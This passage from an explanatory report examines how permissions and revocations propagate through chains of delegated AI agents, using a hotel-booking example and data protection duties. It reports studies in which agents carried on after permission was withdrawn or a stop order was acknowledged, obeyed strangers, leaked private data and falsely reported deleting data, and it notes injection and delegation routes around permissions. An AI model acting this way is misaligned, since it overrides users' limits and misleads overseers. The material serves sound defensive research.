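Simpler methods can cancel too much or too little. If a system cancels everything below the revoked delegation, it also cuts off the hotel agent's work for the conference. If each company cancels only the delegations in its own records, the travel agency may miss an agent that the hotel engaged. A system must also evaluate simultaneous revocations together. If the travel agent and the conference both withdraw and the system checks each withdrawal separately, it will find another valid path each time and leave the hotel agent active even though nobody still authorizes it.

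*VERA* determines who should lose authority but does not notify them. South calls revocation in chains a largely unsolved problem and points to the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a protocol companies use to notify each other of security events. The agents would still depend on every company in the chain to adopt the framework and respond promptly.

#### Work that continues after revocation

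Even revoking a token promptly may not stop the task it authorized. Suppose the travel agency has scheduled a message for the day before arrival to remind the hotel of the guest's special requests. Revoking the travel agent's token does not remove the message from the queue, and the server that sends it may never check the token again.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define what it would take to prove that everything has stopped:

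1. The issuer stops creating any new authority under the revoked permission.
2. Each service blocks further actions under it at the point where they would take effect.
3. The services account for queued work, scheduled jobs, derived credentials and messages in transit.
4. A separate program checks the signed reports and returns one of three results: stopped, not stopped or unknown.

A missing answer counts as unknown, never as stopped. If a service offers no way to inspect or block its pending work, nobody can certify that the task has ended. This rule is stricter than current practice, where a message confirming cancellation often means only that a system received the request.

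Zhu and Wang also allow the shared hotel agent to keep working for the conference, but only after an explicit switch to a permission that does not depend on the revoked one. Without that switch, the agent could finish the user's cancelled task under the conference's authority. Their certificate does not undo anything that happened before the block, and it covers only participating services.

### The Lisbon trip through a chain

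Suppose the user authorizes the booking at 12:00, with narrowing tokens and a cap of 15 minutes on the whole chain. The credentials could look like this:

| Agent | What its credential permits | The diabetes note | Further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Find and book three nights in Lisbon for up to €450 | May pass it to the hotel it books, for this stay | Two more hops |
| Travel agent | Compare hotels and make one booking within the same limit | May pass it to the chosen hotel only | One more hop |
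| Hotel agent | Reserve one room with a refrigerator | May use it for this reservation | None, so it must ask before it engages a translation service |
| Payment agent | Charge the user's card once, up to €450, for this hotel | Not included | None |

A credential restrains an agent only when the agent needs something from a service that checks it. The limits on the note are therefore less firm than the limits on the payment, although they look equally firm in the table. The payment agent cannot overcharge unless a card company accepts the charge, and the card company can check the token. If the travel agent emailed the note to an advertiser, the advertiser would have no reason to ask for a token.

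Suppose the user withdraws permission to share the note at 12:05, while the travel agent is still comparing hotels. The assistant revokes the travel agent's token and issues a new one for the same booking without the note, because these designs typically cancel a whole token or delegation rather than a single permission within it. If the revocation reaches the services in time, the hotel never gets the note, but the travel agent still has a copy.

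In the original example, the user changes their mind a few days later. By then every token has expired, so there is nothing to revoke, but the travel agency and the hotel still have the note in their databases. The assistant can use the delegation record to find which agents had permission to receive the note and notify their companies. The record will not list a company that received the note without permission, and none of these designs includes a standard instruction to delete data or a reply confirming the deletion. Tallam also asks what should happen to results that agents have already derived from data when the permission ends. A hotel's forecast of refrigerator demand might be one such result.

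### Which duties the designs could carry out

The table compares the designs with the duties that data protection law places on controllers and processors.

| Duty | Design that would carry it out | Status | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization of a sub-processor | Named recipients, depth limits and approval requests through CIBA | CIBA is a finished specification; its use for delegation is a draft | Identifies the agent but does not check the guarantees of the company behind it |
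| Acting only on instructions | Structured conditions in narrowing tokens | The structure is a standard; narrowing for agents is at the draft stage | Covers requests to a service, not what the recipient does with the data afterwards |
| Purpose limitation | A free-text description in each delegation | Research | **No standard machine-readable form** |
| Proof of consent | Signed delegation records and the user's signed instruction | Drafts and research | Cannot show that the user understood the question |
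| Audit | Logs of delegations, requests and results | Drafts and research | Misses copies and uses inside a company |
| Deletion | None | None | **Revoking a token does not recall data already sent** |
| Notice of withdrawal | Cascading revocation and shared security signals | Drafts, research and an existing signalling protocol | Announces that a token has ended, not that a person has withdrawn consent |

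The designs are strongest where the processor regime relies on paperwork. In the Polish case of the courier DPD, parcels changed hands with no processing agreement. A service that required a valid delegation token would have refused the equivalent request automatically. Marina Salud withheld its suppliers' contracts from the health department. A signed chain would have shown the suppliers' names with each request. In both cases the law would still require a contract, because a token does not contain everything Article 28(3) requires.

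These designs would have done much less to prevent the copying at Mobius, whose employees copied Deezer's data on systems they were already allowed to use. No token expired or was transferred, so a service would have had nothing to refuse.

The most important gaps are purpose, before the data leave the user, and deletion, afterwards. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that a delegation should define what an agent may do, under which constraints and for what purposes. Their examples, such as "expires in 10 seconds", are constraints that software can evaluate. Prakash requires a description of the purpose, but a phrase such as "arrange the guest's stay" can be interpreted in as many ways as "troubleshooting" could in the European Commission's contract with Microsoft.

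A fixed list of purposes would let software compare one delegation with the next, as consent strings already do for advertising. But agents handle far more varied tasks than advertising systems do, so the list would be either very long or too broad to protect anyone. A list might work within one sector. Hotels, for example, could agree on codes for "room equipment", "dietary needs" and "accessibility", each with a standard deletion date that an auditor could check.

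*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably had all three of these properties: people can trace an agent's important actions to a person, the actions stay within what the person delegated, and the person can contest them afterwards.

### Objections and the designers' replies

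*CAPMAS* criticises token exchange because each delegation needs a separate network request, which slows down a chain of many agents. The designers of narrowing tokens reply that agents can create and check these tokens locally, and Prakash measured an overhead of only a few milliseconds in a test deployment. Computing time is probably a smaller obstacle than getting each hotel, agency and software supplier to change its systems. An assistant gains little from a restricted token if the hotel's software accepts only an ordinary login. Sweeney proposes that the delegation server log in to such services for the agent, so that the services need not change.

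The records also create a privacy problem, because a log that proves who passed the diabetes note to whom also records a person's health, travel and spending. South warns that linking an agent's actions across companies could produce detailed profiles of its user. The token exchange standard advises including only the minimum necessary data and, where possible, identifying the user by a pseudonym.

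*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) lets a token disclose the full chain of agents, part of it, or only the current agent. Disclosing less of the chain limits what each recipient learns, but also what it can verify. For example, a hotel that sees only the travel agent cannot check that the request began with a user. Another option is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these proofs to show that an agent is running approved code for its registered user, without revealing the agent's private configuration.

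Sweeney's central delegation server stores users' login credentials and uses them on the agents' behalf. If the server fails, none of its agents can act, and a thief who broke in could reach every user's accounts. Sweeney argues that the design removes a more likely danger, because an agent that never holds the credentials cannot leak them when an attacker tricks it with hidden instructions in a web page or email. This is a good argument against giving credentials to agents, but storing them all on one server makes that server's security far more important.

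Narrowing tokens don't need a server at every hop, but revoking them is slower. Lin and colleagues replace the central registry with a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. This protects against one company's failure, but entries are hard to erase, so the ledger is a poor place for anything a person may later want deleted. It also publicly links users to their agents.

Combining offline checks with a server looks more practical. Asor's later version describes its offline checks as complementary to Sweeney's server, which offers fast revocation. A hotel could check most requests locally and contact the server only before a payment or before receiving health data. If the server did not answer, the hotel could still hold the room and ask for the note about diabetes later.

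## Tests and incidents involving delegated agents

A user's limit on sharing data can fail for several reasons in a chain of agents. Suppose the note about diabetes, meant only for the hotel, ends up with a medical supplier. The travel agent may not have passed on the limit, the hotel agent may have ignored it, or a thief may have used a stolen token to read the booking without either agent doing anything wrong. Clearer messages between agents would help if the limit was lost but would not stop a thief, so a useful test has to show which of these happened.

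Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 concern limits that were lost or ignored. One operator usually runs all the agents, so the experiments resemble a single company's internal system more than a chain of processors or independent controllers.

### Restrictions that weaken in a handover

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a known restriction survives when one agent describes its work to the next. In each of the 1,296 cases, a reviewing agent found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval for sending a file outside the company. The model then wrote a handover note, and an agent that could not see the original policy read the note and chose an action. Since the reviewer always found the problem, any failure happened during or after the handover.

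| How the note treated the restriction | Restriction lost its force | Agent took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it in full | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised it under fixed headings | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

A restriction could remain in the notes and still fail to stop the next agent. Some notes mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent acknowledged this and sent the file anyway.

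The researchers then ran 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, through two set-ups of the final agent. Without repairs, the agent took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. This fell to zero when the researchers added four items to each note: a label saying "stop", the missing condition, the person who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. In a related comparison, adding only the label prevented every forbidden action, while naming only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4%. For the Lisbon trip, this suggests putting "delete at check-out" in its own field rather than within the booking text.

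Telling the final agent to check for authorization also worked, with forbidden actions in only 1.6% of runs. But the note was still damaged, and any other agent that read it without that instruction could take a forbidden action.

These percentages do not measure how often agents weaken restrictions in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues deliberately prompted the model to write notes in ways likely to cause trouble, and they simulated repeated summaries within a single response. They also told the final agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop just because of a caveat, which probably raised the rate of forbidden actions. Results also differed greatly between models. GPT-5.4-mini never took the forbidden action, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro took it in 58.3% of cases when using extended reasoning.

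An agent can also fail to report a limit to the agent that gave it the task. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one agent asked another to fetch economic figures from the World Bank's website. The site's policy on automated access blocked the second agent, which did not report this, so the first agent kept sending requests that ran into the same policy. A hotel's refusal to accept health data could go unreported in the same way.

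### Private data in messages between agents

An agent may also pass on data that the next agent doesn't need. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models, all released in 2024, on 1,000 scenarios in health care, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario specified which private details the task required. Each model ran every scenario once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

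With two agents, the final answer contained unnecessary private data in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. But the messages between the two agents contained such data in 68.8% of runs, ranging from 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% with Mistral Large. In 41.7% of runs, the data appeared only in internal messages or shared memory, so checking the final answer alone would have missed it.

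Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, about the same as in runs with a weak attacker (70.6%) or a strong one (66.3%), so attackers were not the main cause. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attackers, the rate was 28 to 35%. This difference is more likely due to the choice of scenarios than to attacks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to attacks, but their own main results contradict that.

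The larger test uses a strict definition of a leak, which includes unnecessary sharing between two agents of the same system even if no outsider sees the data. A smaller test is more relevant to chains of companies. In 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62 to 86% of cases. The payment agent in the Lisbon trip would receive the note about diabetes in this way.

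In another comparison, giving agents a privacy instruction reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. The models mostly applied the instruction to what the user would read and not to what they told each other.

Software that searches for exact terms would miss most of these leaks, because 82% of those detected were paraphrases. For instance, a model might replace a diagnostic code with a sentence saying that the patient has diabetes. El Yagoubi and colleagues used other language models to find the paraphrases, and an expert agreed with 94 of 100 detections.

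### Agents that obey strangers

A limit on data is of little use if an agent takes orders from anyone. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat and file storage, and asked twenty researchers to try for two weeks to make them fail. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5.

The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, unless a request looked obviously harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal a social security number but later disclosed the full email containing it, along with bank and medical details. A third treated a request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and refused, but disclosed the owner's private email address while doing so.

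It is hard to tell whether these agents ignored a limit or never had one, because nobody had marked the emails as secret and the agents had no technical restrictions on their tools. Shapira and colleagues report individual cases in which people were trying to cause failures, so their study shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

Delegation adds another way to get around a missing permission. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that lacks permission can ask an agent that has it to take the action, and this works if the second agent assumes the request is legitimate. A signed token would let the second agent's service check whether it is.

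In several cases in the same experiment, agents reported finishing a task when they had not, and some of the confidential information they said they had deleted was still accessible. A message from the hotel agent that it has erased the note would therefore be weak evidence that the note is gone.

### Permission withdrawn during a task

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested whether agents stop when they lose permission. An agent prepared a change to a record, with a general instruction to act only while its approval and the attached conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a condition. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some could look up the current status. The table shows how many agents completed the change without valid permission.

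| Model | No signal | Notice | Status available on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.

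The GPT and Claude models almost always respected withdrawals they learned of. The option to look up the status helped GPT, which checked after 34 of 36 changes, but Sonnet checked after only 12. Sending agents a notice is therefore safer than relying on them to check, just as an event listener on a website is more reliable than a single check of the visitor's choice. The first column provides little evidence about obedience, since an agent that receives no signal often cannot know that its approval is gone.

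Ordinary performance tests can hide this problem. Santos-Grueiro also withdrew permission just before the first change in three tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Four of the models went ahead with the change in all their runs, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database. Zhou and Zhang likewise note in their survey that completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority.

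Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, got much worse results from explicit orders to stop. All 40 agents running GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini continued checking a server's health after receiving an order to halt. Half received the order in a command's output, and none of those mentioned it. The other 20 received it in the conversation and acknowledged it, but still finished the job. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

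The 20 agents that acknowledged the order are the clearest evidence in these studies that a limit can reach an agent and have no effect. The others are harder to judge, because an agent has good reason to distrust commands in a tool's output, where an attacker could have put them. Santos-Grueiro's notices worked better, perhaps because the GPT and Claude models in that study were newer and their instructions stated in advance that permission could lapse.

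#### Stop buttons that stop only part of the work

Even an agent that follows instructions may keep acting if the software that runs it doesn't stop properly. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six common frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, a second action running in parallel could go ahead during the pause. For example, if the assistant asked the user whether it may tell the medical supplier about the diabetes, another part of the same task could send the message before the user answered.

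This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. But in ordinary τ-bench tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw had no effect. Khan also found that actions could still take effect after a user cancelled the task.

Stopping a chain that spans several companies is even harder. *Airlock* (2026) reports that the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, lets an operator cancel only one task at a time and does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. Someone would have to find and cancel each task in the Lisbon trip separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that withdrawing consent during a long task must interrupt the agents, because a consent check at the start will miss the withdrawal.

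### What the authorization designs blocked

Several of these researchers also tested a remedy.

| Design | What it blocked | Legitimate work it cost |
|---|---|---|
| CommitGate (Santos-Grueiro): checks permission at the moment a change takes effect | All 28 changes that the LangChain framework would otherwise have made without permission | 16 refusals because someone had edited a field the agent had not read |
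| SoundGate (Khan): every action must pass through an outside gate | Every violation found in the six frameworks | None in the τ-bench tasks |
| Halt interceptor (Munirathinam): ends the agent's run when a stop order appears | 120 of 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 when agents could choose | None in 60 runs without a stop order |
| Message filter (El Yagoubi and colleagues): removes private data between agents | Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4% | Completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9% |

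The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the interceptor is bound to stop an agent once it sees the order, as Munirathinam acknowledges, and Santos-Grueiro scored CommitGate using the same rule that CommitGate applied. These tests show mainly that the designs work with real software and that agents can continue after a refusal. When CommitGate stopped the GPT and Claude models from publishing code to a location they had lost permission to use, they switched to a permitted one in 11 of 12 runs and gave up in the other.

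The message filter is only a prototype, and it mostly harmed tasks in which one agent legitimately needed private data from another. For example, a filter that removed every mention of diabetes would be fine for the payment agent, but the hotel might not know why the guest is asking for a refrigerator.

Delay was a minor problem. SoundGate added about 1 millisecond to each change. CommitGate added less than 1 millisecond compared with a simpler permission check, though approving and making a change across two services took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. Competition for the same record was a bigger problem. When sixteen workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the others' approvals out of date.

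Tallam collects results for several other designs. Prakash's signed tokens blocked all 600 attempted attacks. A monitor by Palumbo and colleagues raised agents' compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. Chen's protocol let 79.5% of actions go ahead automatically, sent 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%, but some of the blocked actions may have been legitimate. Tallam also cites a formal proof for Parakhin's limit on how many times an agent can use a token.

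Santos-Grueiro and Khan also provide computer-checked proofs, but these cover a model of each design, not the full software. Khan partly addressed this limitation by comparing the gate's code with the model over 12 million operations and found no differences. The guarantees still depend on every action passing through the gate.

CommitGate has two further limits that matter for the Lisbon trip. When one company grants the permission and another holds the record, the permission passes between them as a single-use reservation, which can remain valid until it expires even if the user has withdrawn consent. CommitGate also does not cover information an agent has already disclosed.

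### Failures outside the laboratory

Similar faults have occurred in products that people use. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security flaws, since corrected, in three of them: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Twelve allowed the agent to do something other than what the user had approved, such as run a command whose details differed from those on the screen. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. Thirteen of the 17 were in OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence about agents in general, and a published flaw has not necessarily been exploited. Khan also collected 13 public reports of incidents in which agents repeated an action or carried on after a cancellation.

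In August 2025, thieves stole OAuth tokens from the systems of Drift, the software firm Salesloft's chat agent for company websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and each connection gave Drift a token for that company's account. The thieves used the tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. They did not need anyone's password, because the tokens were genuine.

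The copying began around 8 August and went on for at least ten days. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens at once, so customers did not have to cancel them individually. Google's investigators later warned that tokens for other services connected to Drift might also be compromised, and customers had to replace those too. Cancelling the tokens could not recover the copied data, which included passwords and keys for other systems.

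Every customer had authorized Drift but not the thieves. The theft did not require any AI model to disobey anyone, so clearer instructions or more obedient agents would have made no difference. Tying each token to a private key, as Niyikiza proposes, would have helped only if the thieves could not also take or use the key.

### How well the tests represent real chains

The table shows which causes of failure each source can detect.

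| Source | Limit never arrived | Limit arrived but had no effect | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, by examining the note | Yes, by examining the action separately | No |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | No | Partly, in the test of privacy instructions | No |
| Shapira and colleagues | Unclear, because the limits were implicit | Unclear, for the same reason | No |
| Santos-Grueiro | Yes, in the runs without a signal | Yes, in the runs with a notice | No |
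| Munirathinam | No | Yes, especially when agents acknowledged the order | No |
| Khan | Yes, when a pause does not reach a parallel action | No | No |
| Drift theft | No | No | Yes |

None of the experiments followed a user's limit through several independent companies. The tests of withdrawal mainly used one agent at a time, and AgentLeak used two. Real chains may do worse. Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 pointed out that agents behave differently when chained together than when tested alone, and that the necessary logs may belong to another company (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*). However, several experiments used models that are now old or situations designed to cause failures, which could make the results look worse than current practice.

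A test in which nothing goes wrong is not reassuring by itself either. Zhou and Zhang recommend also checking which unauthorized actions the agent could have taken, since it may not have tried them. There is little evidence from working systems, but Tallam cites a 90-day deployment of nine agents in health care, in which automated security tests found four serious flaws.

Enforcement against processors offers no direct precedent for AI agents. The fines on Vodafone, McDonald's and Mobius all concerned chains of companies in which no AI agents were involved. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns an agent, but it is a private dispute over one company's assistant, so it does not show how a supervisory authority would divide responsibility among the operators of several agents.
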